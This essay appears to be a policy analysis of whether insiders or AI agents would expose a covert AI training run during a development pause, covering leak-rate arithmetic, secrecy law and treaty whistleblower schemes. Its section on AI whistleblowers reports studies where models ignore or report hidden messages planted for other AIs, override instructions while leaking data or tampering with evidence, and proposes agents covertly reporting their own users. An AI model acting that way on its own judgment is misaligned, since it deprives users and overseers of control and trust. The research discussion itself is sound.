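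Grimes also made a mathematical mistake. Some of his graphs showed that, in groups that shrink as members die, the secret became less likely to have already come out as time passed. That probability can't fall, because a leaked secret can't become secret again. A reader called nmrqip pointed out the error in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016). In *Correction* (2016), Grimes fixed the equations for shrinking groups and noted that his main conclusions had assumed a group of constant size.

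Even after the correction, Grimes's formula caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, however many people know the secret. A conspiracy of a billion people would therefore have a 37% chance of staying secret through its first year. The cap makes almost no difference when leaks are rare but a large difference when they are common, so the formula above leaves it out.

In the discussion nmrqip started, the paper's editor at the journal argued that three estimates were better than none. The economist Richard Tol replied that three cases were too few to support any conclusion. For an AI pause, Tol's objection seems the more serious one. The highest of the three rates is 60 times the lowest, and all three come from government bodies, so they are very weak evidence about companies.

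### Two hundred people or twenty

The worked example therefore uses invented rates for h, 0.02 at a company and 0.0005 in a state programme, where people who talk risk prison. The state rate is about twice Grimes's highest estimate. The table shows the results over half a year.

| Project | Expected disclosures | Chance of at least one disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 200 informed people at a company | 2 | 86% |
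| 20 informed people at a company | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 informed people in a state programme | 0.05 | 5% |
| 20 informed people in a state programme | 0.005 | 0.5% |

The company seems much more likely to leak than the state, but it can offset much of the difference by telling fewer people. To keep the chance of a disclosure over half a year at about 5%, the company could tell only five people, while the state could tell about 200.

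The chance of a leak also depends on how long the project must stay secret. If that is only six weeks, the minimum length of Anthropic's training delay, the chance is 37% rather than 86% for the 200-person company project, and under 5% for the 20-person one. Hagen points out that many conspiracies succeed if they stay secret just long enough to achieve their purpose. If the pause lasted five years, even the 20-person company project would have an 86% chance of leaking.

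The company rate may be too high. If Volkswagen's engineers had each had a 2% yearly chance of talking, the 40 or so who knew about the emissions cheating would have had less than one chance in a thousand of all staying quiet for nine years. A rate of 0.2% would have given them about an even chance. At that rate, the 200-person AI project would have only an 18% chance of leaking in half a year. AI researchers may well be more willing to talk than car engineers, since many have publicly criticised their employers. But nearly all of those critics have described their fears rather than revealed specific secrets.

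### What silence proves

If a covert project would probably leak, hearing nothing is evidence that it does not exist. Suppose 100 companies have promised to pause and 20 are secretly cheating, each with 200 informed staff. An outsider who can't tell them apart should start by giving each company a 20% chance of cheating. After half a year, insiders will have exposed about 17 of the 20 cheats. That leaves 3 cheats among the 83 unexposed companies, so the outsider's estimate for each of those should fall to about 3%.

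With state programmes of the same size, insiders would expose only one of the 20 cheats. That would leave 19 cheats among the remaining 99, so the outsider's suspicion would barely change.

The general formula, for a starting suspicion p, is:

p × exp(−NhT) ÷ [p × exp(−NhT) + (1 − p)]

| Project | Suspicion at the start | Suspicion after half a year of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 200 informed people at a company | 20% | 3% |
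| 20 informed people at a company | 20% | 17% |
| 200 informed people in a state programme | 20% | 19% |

An outsider will rarely know how big a secret team would be. If teams of 20 and 200 were equally likely, half a year without a leak would lower the suspicion that a company has a secret project from 20% to 11%. About 86% of the remaining suspicion would be of a team of 20. The lack of leaks is therefore much better evidence against a large secret project than against a small one.

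The calculation also assumes that every disclosure reaches the outsider and convinces them. Hagen describes several apparent confessions, some about political assassinations, that never persuaded officials or the press. An insider might also tell a regulator who keeps the report secret. If only half of the disclosures from the 200-person company project reached and convinced the outsider, silence would lower the suspicion only to 8%, not 3%.

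### Where the formula goes wrong

People on the same team influence one another. They share a manager, hear the same justification for the project, and can see what happens to anyone who objects. Suppose that everyone on half of all 200-person teams has a 4% yearly chance of talking, and nobody on the other half would ever talk. The average is still 2%, but the chance of a leak in half a year falls from 86% to 49%. When people tend to stay silent together, adding more of them to a project makes less difference than the formula implies.

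Insiders can also influence each other to speak. Someone might come forward because a respected colleague has resigned, or because they discover that others share their doubts. Once one person has talked, others may confirm the story, as they did at Theranos. Confirmation makes outsiders much more likely to believe the first disclosure, though it doesn't affect whether that disclosure happens.

Companies and states also choose whom to tell. A chief executive who wanted to break a pause would choose 20 employees who seemed unlikely to talk. If those 20 were only a tenth as likely to talk as their colleagues, the chance of a leak in half a year would fall from 18% to 2%. Grimes likewise expected the leak rate to vary with how invested people are in the secret. Surveys of all AI company staff could therefore be misleading, because the people who say they would speak out are the least likely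 to get onto the project.

Members of a small team are easier to suspect, which gives them another reason to keep quiet. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) proposes a reporting system in which anyone accused of making a report could plausibly deny it, while auditors could still use the reports to decide where to look. If the system worked, it could help most on small teams, such as one of 20 people.

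Finally, some reports are false. Suppose an honest project had a 5% chance of producing a false report in half a year. A report about the 200-person company project would raise the outsider's suspicion from 20% to about 81%, because a real breach there would be much more likely than an honest project to produce one. But in the state programme, a real breach would also have a 5% chance of producing a report. With these numbers, neither a report nor silence would change the outsider's suspicion of the state.

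### How many people have to know?

A company's leaders can reduce N without dismissing anyone by keeping most employees from recognising the breach. State programmes have done this for decades. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how officials compartmentalised plans so that no single leak would reveal too much.

AI companies have begun to limit which employees can know about a project, to protect their methods from rivals and spies. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had been admitted to it. There is little public evidence about how common such rules are or how well staff follow them. But a company that already has them can start a covert project without attracting much attention, because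 employees are used to colleagues who can't say what they are working on.

A large covert training run is hard to hide from some staff, such as whoever allocates the chips and the engineers who fix the run when it fails. But even they could believe that the company is training a permitted safety model, especially if the researchers who know the model's real purpose work on another floor.

Outsiders can raise N again. Scher suggests that companies could be required to submit regular statements that no forbidden research is under way, signed by at least five employees from different divisions. A cheating company would need signatories who were willing to lie or who knew nothing. Scher thinks a highly competent cheat could manage this, probably by choosing employees who knew nothing. The statements might work better if outsiders picked the signatories and included whoever ran the chips.

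### Research on eight chips

A covert project can also be small because its research may need little computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Barnett used the original research paper on each improvement to estimate how much computing power its experiments had used. About half of the improvements could have been developed with no more than eight H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and eight of these fit in a single server.

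One of the 36 was the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Its eight inventors trained their models on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100. At a leak rate of 2%, if eight people at a company did similar work in secret for half a year, the chance of a disclosure would be under 8%. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice the machine either. Scher, who cites Barnett's result, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

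But Barnett counted each improvement equally, so half of the improvements may account for less than half of the progress. Scher cites later research which found that several of the most important improvements work much better in large models than in small ones. A secret team could invent such a method on eight chips without knowing whether it was any good. Barnett also counted only published experiments, which leaves out much of the later work of testing ideas at scale, as well as failed experiments, which a covert team would also have.

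The figures also exclude the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as reinforcement learning, which has become a much larger part of AI development. Among the improvements that needed significant computation, the amount needed grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the trends continued, a typical improvement in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. Barnett notes, however, that researchers short of chips would probably find ways to use fewer.

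A small team could therefore secretly develop new methods during a pause, but it would need more chips, and probably more people, to turn them into a better frontier model. It could avoid much of the risk of a leak by waiting until the pause ended to build that model. The company could then openly use what the team had learned, and its competitors might see only that its next model was surprisingly good.

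### When AI systems replace the witnesses

Automation reduces the number of people a covert project needs, whatever its size. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, but software dealt with nearly all of them, and engineers had to step in significantly only three times. AI agents now also do much of the research, so human researchers have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

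If automation cut a company's secret team from 200 people to five, the chance of a disclosure within six months would fall from 86% to 5%. The company's project would then be no more likely to leak than the 200-person state programme in the earlier example. The five would probably also be senior people with the most to lose. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, on how a small group could use AI to seize power, warns that just a few executives or officials could end up controlling the most dangerous capabilities.

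The remaining staff may also understand less of what they see. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that as AI systems take over research, employees could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot misconduct. Someone who reads an AI agent's weekly summary is much less likely to notice a forbidden experiment than someone who ran it.

Scher expects that once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project will still need computing power but not human experts. Outsiders would then mainly have to look for its chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that they could not completely rule out a deliberately hidden data centre with the power of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. It estimates that outsiders might be unable to trace the owners of roughly one million of the about 20 million AI chips produced. It recommends whistleblower programmes to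 help find what outsiders miss, but automating the research would leave fewer people who could report the project.

Automation helps whistleblowers in one way, because AI agents work through written instructions and logs. An insider with access to these could find much better evidence than a memory of a conversation. But the company could restrict access, and would have a good security reason for doing so.

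### Would an AI system report its own company?

The AI agents on a secret project would see more of it than any human. The evidence so far suggests that they can report wrongdoing, but that whether they do depends heavily on their instructions and on who would receive the report.

Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, gave four AI models simulated errands, such as checking a reservation. Some of the pages the models read contained a message telling another AI system to do something harmful, such as cancel the reservation and conceal the change. When the message was in plain text and nobody had asked the models to report such messages, they told their user in only 16 of 128 sessions that the message was for another AI. With one added sentence asking them to mention such messages, they did so in 127 of 128.

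When the harmful message was in a simple cipher, the same request raised the reporting rate by about 55 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol went from never reporting the coded messages to always reporting them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only slightly, partly because its provider's filters cut off most of those sessions. In all these tests, the models were reporting to their own user. On a covert training run, the user would probably be one of the people breaking the pause and would have no reason to ask for reports.

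Some models do contact outsiders. *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* tested open models in 128 workplace scenarios where they processed documents suggesting wrongdoing. The models overrode their instructions in up to 47.7% of cases. This figure is a poor measure of good judgement because it includes leaking data and tampering with evidence as well as outside whistleblowing.

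Whether a model discloses wrongdoing also depends on the recipient. *Why did my model do that?* describes an experiment in which a model disclosed the same wrongdoing to a company's board in 88% of trials, to a reporter in 29% and to a regulator in 23%. Disclosure seemed to depend more on the recipient's financial stake in the company than on their ability to put things right. If the board had ordered the company to break a pause, such a model would mostly report the breach to people who already knew about it.

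Test results also depend on what counts as a report. SnitchBench, a test that the programmer Simon Willison recreated in 2025, counts attempts to contact the government or the media but not emails to a company's compliance office. A model could therefore score zero even after alerting the people best placed to stop a rogue team.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 blew the whistle only in scenarios where an organisation was deliberately concealing serious harm, according to the company's report on the model, quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*. A covert training run could easily look like one of these scenarios. But Anthropic calls the behaviour unintended, and advises against giving the model powerful tools where it might come across evidence of such concealment. Outside tests, none of the OpenAI agents involved in the events around the Hugging Face attack alerted a human.

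A company could probably prevent its AI agents from exposing a covert project. *Investigating Alignment Conflicts* found that abliteration, a way of editing a model to make it refuse less often, also reduced whistleblowing to outsiders. The company could also train the model not to report, or run it on a network with no outside connection.

Copies of one model with the same instructions will tend to behave alike, so if one ignores a breach, most of the others probably will too. Adding a million agents to N in the formula, as if each were a separate witness, would therefore make a leak look almost certain when it might be very unlikely.

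### Should AI systems be able to report?

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle and that the systems they work in should allow it. *AIs as Whistleblowers* makes a more detailed case for whistleblowing by agents inside AI companies. In its example, an agent improving some training code discovers that an outside account has access to unreleased models. The agent traces the change to its own user, who has also switched off the security alerts. Telling the user would only warn the culprit, and no other human may be reading the code, so the agent reports the evidence through the company's whistleblowing channel without telling the user. Unlike a human employee, the agent also doesn't risk losing shares or income by reporting.

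Under the proposal, an agent that noticed something odd would look for an innocent explanation before deciding whether to report it. If someone had removed three safety tests, for instance, the agent might look for a record showing that the tests were unreliable and that better ones had replaced them.

False alarms are still a serious objection because AI systems do so much work. If a company ran 100,000 agent sessions a day and only one in 10,000 led to a mistaken report, its investigators would receive about 1,800 false reports in half a year. A true report about a broken pause could easily get lost among them. Agents may also lack context, such as a legal exception that the company's lawyers approved but didn't record where the agent can see it. A malicious employee could also plant evidence for an agent to find.

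To report a user without warning them, an AI agent may need a private workspace and reasoning that the user can't read. Safety researchers worry about this privacy because a misaligned AI system could use it to plan something harmful. *AIs as Whistleblowers* suggests keeping the workspace visible to the company's monitors and to the people who review whistleblowing reports. That is sensible when one employee is stealing a model, but it offers little protection when the chief executive is breaking a pause, because the monitors work for the chief executive.

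An agent could bypass the company's leaders by reporting to a regulator, but a mistaken report might expose trade secrets or trigger an investigation of an innocent company. Few companies would voluntarily allow such reports. *AIs as Whistleblowers* suggests that governments may have to require companies to allow them, as they already require whistleblowing policies for human staff.

A less drastic option is to let outsiders question a company's AI research agents. The models that Guey and colleagues tested reported far more when someone asked them to, so an embedded evaluator could ask the agents what they had worked on that week. The evaluator would still need some way to confirm that these were the agents doing the research, and that nobody had deleted their records or told them what to say.

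## What changes when an AI company works under state secrecy?

A private company can do secret work for a government without becoming part of it. Most of the staff at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, now work for a private contractor called Triad. They hold government clearances and can go to prison for disclosing weapon designs. An AI company could be in a similar position, perhaps for a single project, while the rest of its staff continue to work on commercial products.

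The US government can't make a company's files secret just by declaring them so, though. The presidential order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. Information from a training run that a company pays for and carries out for itself normally falls outside the order. To make the run legally secret, the government needs some legal authority over it, and employees keep more of their protections under some kinds of authority than others.

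### Classified contracts

A government usually brings a company into secret work through a contract. It first clears the company, including its senior managers, and then the staff who will do the work. It also tells the company which facts about the project are classified.

AI companies already have such contracts. Anthropic was the first major developer to put its models on classified American networks. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use them for "all lawful purposes", and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. As far as is publicly known, these contracts mainly concern the use of finished models, so they don't make the companies' ordinary training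 runs secret, but a contract to train a new model for an intelligence agency could make a training run secret.

Moving a run under such a contract would take time. A clearance often takes months to get, most AI company staff don't have one, and foreign citizens generally can't get one. The company would have to leave out some of its best researchers. People who had worked on the run earlier would still know about it, even though they hadn't signed a government secrecy agreement. The Espionage Act can apply to them even without a clearance, but they may not realise the run has become classified.

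### The contractor whistleblower laws

Two similar federal statutes protect employees of government contractors. One, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers contractors for the Pentagon and NASA, and the other, 41 U.S.C. 4712, covers contractors for most other agencies.

Under section 4712 of the U.S. Code, a contractor may not punish an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of a violation of law related to a federal contract, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She can go to a member of Congress, an inspector general, a law enforcement official or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, among others, but the list does not include the press.

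Federal law generally doesn't protect AI company staff who warn of a danger that breaks no law. Staff at a company that sells to a federal agency may be a partial exception, because section 4712's wording on danger doesn't mention the contract. The company would probably argue that the statute protects only people who work on the contract. Section 4712 also covers subcontractors' employees, so it could protect some outside evaluators whom California's SB 53 leaves out.

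Someone who suffers retaliation can complain to the agency's inspector general, who has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency can then order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the agency refuses, or 210 days pass without an order, she can sue and ask for a jury. The company can't make her sign these rights away. A federal official's request to fire her doesn't excuse the company either, unless the official had the authority to give a binding order and gave one.

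These protections mostly disappear when the customer is an intelligence agency. Section 4712 doesn't cover a disclosure by an intelligence contractor's employee if the disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activity, or if the employee discovered the information while working for the agency. The Pentagon's procurement rules (DFARS) contain the same exception for military contractors. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Protection Law for Employees of Government Contractors and Grantees* lists the FBI, CIA, Defense Intelligence Agency and NSA among the agencies whose work falls outside both statutes.

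Suppose an engineer's company has secretly resumed a paused training run under a classified contract. If the customer is an army research office, she can report a danger to the Pentagon's inspector general and eventually sue over any retaliation. If the customer is the NSA, only the intelligence community's own rules protect her, and they ban reprisals but don't let her sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2018) recorded disagreement over whether those rules protect contractors well enough. Either way, she can give classified details only to people authorised to receive them, because section 4712 creates no new right to disclose classified information.

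### What SB 53 leaves to Washington

SB 53 lets some safety staff report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A California Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion among the amendments to the bill.

The exclusion would clearly apply if a federal agency trained a dangerous model itself. If a company trained it under contract, an employee could argue that the training was the company's activity, while the company would argue that it was the government's. The exclusion's wording doesn't settle which is right. The answer would affect other staff too, because SB 53's rules on frameworks and public statements are mostly about catastrophic risk. If a risk doesn't count as catastrophic, a false statement about it may not be a violation that they can report.

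The word "lawful" helps the employee if Congress has written the pause into law, because a federal agency that broke the pause would be acting unlawfully. If the pause is only a promise, or an international agreement that Congress never enacted, the government could break it without violating American law.

As a second concession, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A contract requiring the company to hide a run would conflict with a duty to publish information about it. It is less clear whether such a contract would also override the ban on firing an employee who reported the run to the state attorney general. The employee may be unable to find out, since the contract may be classified.

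Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, contains neither of these exceptions. But a state law can't authorise her to give classified information to a state official who isn't cleared to receive it. SB 53 also names "a federal authority" as a possible recipient, which is little help if that authority ordered the run. The Institute for Law & AI points out that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

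### Patents and export controls

The government can also restrict information that it hasn't classified. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes publication would harm national security. More than 6,000 such orders are in force, and violating one can bring up to two years in prison. But an order requires a patent application, and AI companies usually keep their training methods as trade secrets rather than patenting them. An order would also cover only information about the invention, so an engineer who left out how the method worked could still report that a forbidden run was under way, with her normal protections.

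Export controls apply more widely. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send particular technology abroad, and wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen who is not a permanent resident can count as an export, even if both people are in California. A company might therefore have to keep many of its researchers away from a controlled model, leaving fewer people who could recognise a breach.

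These controls don't remove an employee's right to report to American officials. The fact that a run exists is probably not controlled technology, but the logs and code that would prove it could be. An engineer who sent them to the EU's AI Office, or to a government that had signed the pause, might commit an export crime even though nothing she sent was classified.

### A government takeover

A president who wanted to take complete control of an AI company would probably need new legislation, because the Supreme Court blocked President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. But the Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president make companies put government orders first, and the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026.

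Congress could also make certain AI research secret wherever it takes place. The Atomic Energy Act does this for nuclear weapon designs, including those that a private person works out without government help. A similar law for AI would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects research publications, and it would be hard to apply to methods that thousands of people already know.

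Staff could even be better protected if they became government employees, provided that their work was unclassified and they did not join an intelligence agency. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger, even to a newspaper, unless a statute forbids the disclosure or the information is classified. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government was cutting protection on long flights during a hijacking alert. His agency fired him for disclosing sensitive information, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency's internal regulations did not count as a law forbidding the disclosure. An engineer at a private AI company has no comparable right to talk to a reporter. She could gain one by becoming a federal employee, but she would lose it as soon as the government classified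 the project, which it would presumably do if the project were breaking a pause.

### How close the government came in 2026

By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all had agreements that let the government test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that brought the intelligence agencies further into the process. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

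The order is about releases and contains little on training. James Sanders, one of several researchers who annotated it in CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), points out that it doesn't cover models used only internally and could encourage companies to keep more of them in-house. It therefore wouldn't cover a secret training run during a pause. Three days after the order, Trump signed a related memorandum on AI for national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the memorandum's required work on securing data centres and AI technology could include joint research and development with industry. Such work could lead to classified projects, though nothing in the memorandum suggests that the government plans to hide a training run.

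The order also said it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. On 26 June the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, as Stratfor reported. The same day, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request but objected to this kind of process as a long-term default. Both Anthropic models returned on 1 July, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare.

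The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Conner works, calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". It concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. Control over releases falls far short of control over training, but a company that has just lost two products for almost three weeks would find it hard to refuse a quiet request to continue a training run. The same powers could help a government enforce a pause.

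The administration has kept the framework secret. Fortune (2026) reported that companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August. Even the companies involved in the process were essentially relying on memory of what the framework contained, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An employee who suspected her company of breaking the framework would have no text to check her suspicion against.

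Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). It then refused to produce the main documents, despite an agreement made that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the withheld documents include a seven-page text of the framework dated 31 July. The government claimed three exemptions for that text, one of which covers classified information. If that exemption applies, at least part of the rules that American AI companies are following is classified, and staff who have heard the rules described may not know which part.

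Outside scrutiny was also shrinking. According to Gizmodo, officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing unit to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the administration implemented the order. Conner asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, foreign evaluators such as Britain's AI Security Institute could lose their access and their chance to notice a breach.

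### Staff at Chinese AI companies

China's leading AI developers are companies too. DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund, and Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong. But their staff face some restrictions that Americans would associate with secret government work.

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the American government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and say whom they had met after they returned. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, China stopped two founders of the AI company Manus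 from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta.

These reports rely largely on unnamed sources and don't show that every engineer faces such limits. But senior researchers are the most likely both to face them and to know about a secret run. Several insiders who exposed state weapons programmes had to leave their countries to do it.

China's state-secrets law applies to companies as well as officials, and it can cover science and technology. An employee can't always tell in advance what is secret. Xue Feng, an American geologist, bought a commercial database about China's oil industry for his employer. The authorities declared it a state secret only after the sale, and a court sentenced him to eight years in prison in 2010. Even when the information isn't a state secret, someone who illegally gives a company's trade secrets to a person or organisation abroad can get up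 to five years in prison, or more in serious cases.

Some Chinese AI staff still speak publicly. At a conference in November 2025, a DeepSeek researcher said he expected AI to have a negative effect on society. In July 2025, someone claiming to work on Huawei's Pangu models posted a long anonymous account online, accusing the team of passing off other companies' models as its own. Huawei denied copying. The post made a specific technical allegation, which American insiders have rarely done, but it embarrassed a company rather than exposing a project that the government wanted to hide.

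An engineer could also report her employer to the authorities. Chinese market regulators pay up to one million yuan (about $140,000) for reports of serious violations, with higher rates for insiders. If the Chinese government ordered a pause and a company secretly broke it, a similar scheme could work well, unless officials had approved the breach.

### Company or legal system?

The best argument that the legal system matters more than the employer compares this Chinese engineer with an American air marshal. She works for a private company, but she can't count on an independent court, an opposition politician or a newspaper that is free to print her story. The air marshal had all three despite working for the state. The American company employee's advantages also depend on these institutions. OpenAI dropped its exit terms because reporters could publish them, and SB 53 is useful only if a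 judge will rule against a powerful company. On this view, a pause at a Chinese company would be about as hard to police as one in a Chinese state laboratory.

The opposing argument compares people within one country. Suppose a company in San Francisco moves a training run under an NSA contract. An engineer on that run loses the contractor statutes' right to sue, even if her office and chips stay the same. She can no longer describe the run to California's attorney general, and telling a reporter about it becomes a serious crime. Reality Winner went to prison in the United States and David Shayler was refused a public-interest defence in Britain, despite both countries' free press and courts. In China, too, someone who posts about a company's copied model probably takes a smaller risk than someone who posts about a military one.

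The second argument is the stronger one for the United States, and the first is the stronger one for China. In both countries, though, an insider's chances depend heavily on whether the government wants the secret exposed. If it doesn't, an American engineer is better off because she has more people to turn to, but she loses many of them when the work is done under a classified contract.

A government that planned to break a pause through a company would run less risk of disclosure if it signed the classified contract before the run began. With the invented leak rates used earlier, a run that 200 people know about has an 86% chance of a disclosure within six months at a company and a 5% chance in a state programme. If a company moves the run and all 200 people under a classified contract after three months, the chance is about 64%, nearly all of it from the first three months.

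## Could a treaty make it safe for insiders in a state programme to report?

A scientist working on a classified training run that violates a pause on AI development can lawfully report it only to people in the government that is violating the pause. A treaty could allow the scientist to report to foreign inspectors as well, and oblige each government not to punish the scientist for doing so. Physicists and lawyers have proposed this for nuclear weapons since the 1940s, but governments have rarely shown much interest. Several proposals for AI agreements revive the idea and give more detail about how the scientist would get a message out.

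### Inspection by the people

In 1946 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that citizens could help verify compliance with an agreement on nuclear weapons. Lewis Bohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the idea in the 1950s. *Psychological inspection* (1960), a RAND paper, proposed seeking evidence of violations from people rather than from physical searches. A government might hide a missile from inspectors, but the people who built it would still know it existed.

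Bohn wanted the treaty to require each government to outlaw keeping a breach secret from the inspectors, and to treat failure to publicise that law as a major violation. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed rewards for informants, and asylum for them and their families. Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and could recover if the information was wrong.

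*Societal Verification* (Joseph Rotblat, 1993) revived these proposals after the Cold War. Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, argued that reporting a breach should be every citizen's right and duty under both the treaty and national law, so that telling an international inspector would no longer be treason. He thought technical methods could verify deep cuts in nuclear arsenals but not complete abolition, because a state could gain a great deal by hiding just a few bombs. An AI pause would be similarly hard to verify, since a state could do useful research with too few chips for satellites to detect.

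There is some evidence that people would be willing to report. In a 1958 poll in six democracies, at least half of the respondents in each country said they would report a secret attempt to make forbidden weapons. Scientists and engineers were more willing than everyone else (84% against 69%). But the pollsters asked about "someone" in the country making the weapons, and Portnoy (1971) pointed out in *Arms Control Procedure* that respondents may not have realised this could mean their own government.

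Portnoy thought the scheme needed enough people who were willing to report, could recognise a violation and had a safe way to communicate. It also needed inspectors who could tell whether a report was true. He expected willingness to be the hardest condition to meet. He thought a legal duty to report probably wouldn't help much, because people tend to do nothing when their government gives them contradictory instructions.

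### Why governments preferred satellites

In 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would let the whole population report violations to an international agency. Khrushchev said he would sign such a proposal at any time. Nobody seems to have held him to it, and his government severely restricted contact with foreigners, so he may not have meant it.

The American government was worried about spying, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a Princeton University workshop report. States also developed spy planes and satellites, which they could control themselves. These suited the superpowers' later agreements, which mostly limited missiles and other things large enough to count from above. A government that could photograph its rival's missile silos had little reason to let its own citizens talk to that rival.

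The workshop report also describes a "Rotblat clause", which would have protected citizens who reported breaches of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The negotiators did not agree to it, even though none of them represented a nuclear-armed state.

By then, societal verification had come to mean something less threatening to governments. Bansak (2012) imagined people monitoring a nuclear test ban with seismic detectors on their phones. *Redefining Societal Verification*, from the nuclear security organisation NTI, explored the use of social media and commercial satellite images. These methods don't require anyone to be disloyal, but they would miss a research team working on a few computers in a locked building.

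### What the AI proposals offer

Insiders are attractive for checking compliance with an AI agreement partly because few other methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most methods needed years of research, but judged that whistleblower programmes and interviews were likely to be effective and had strong precedents. These two methods could also test many kinds of claim, including claims about how a country develops its models and how many chips it produces.

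*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, alongside three that use chips or sensors. A whistleblower reveals a breach on purpose, whereas an interviewee may do so by accident, for example by contradicting a colleague. Intelligence services don't need the other side's cooperation, but third countries can struggle to check their reports. The human layers also support the technical ones, because a state needs people to tamper with a sensor, and those people could expose it. Baker and colleagues designed the system to oversee thousands of chips in use for several months, so it could miss a smaller or shorter breach.

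Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned large training runs and any research likely to lead to AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The whistleblower article would:

- protect anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, including officials, contractors and suppliers
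- extend that protection to family members and close associates
- forbid dismissal, prosecution, imprisonment, travel restrictions and other retaliation
- cancel any contract term that limits such reports
- require secure reporting channels, with anonymity for those who want it
- commit governments to offering asylum, safe-conduct travel documents and help with secure transit.

A government that mistreated a whistleblower would commit a further violation of the treaty. The nuclear non-proliferation system, by contrast, does not protect informants from their own governments, as Scher and colleagues point out, so any protection has to come from domestic law.

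### From a closed laboratory to an inspector

Suppose the United States and China have both ratified this draft treaty. A scientist at a secret military laboratory in one of the two countries is helping to train a model the treaty bans, and she wants to tell the inspectors.

An insider can't safely use her phone to report, because encryption doesn't help if a camera is recording her screen or the phone contains spyware. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors have their own secure building near the workplace, and that the treaty require the state to send relevant staff there regularly. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody outside could tell who had something to report.

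These visits would need few inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. If each made four 20-minute visits a year, the visits would take about 6,700 hours, roughly the working time of four full-time interviewers. The secure buildings would probably cost more than the staff.

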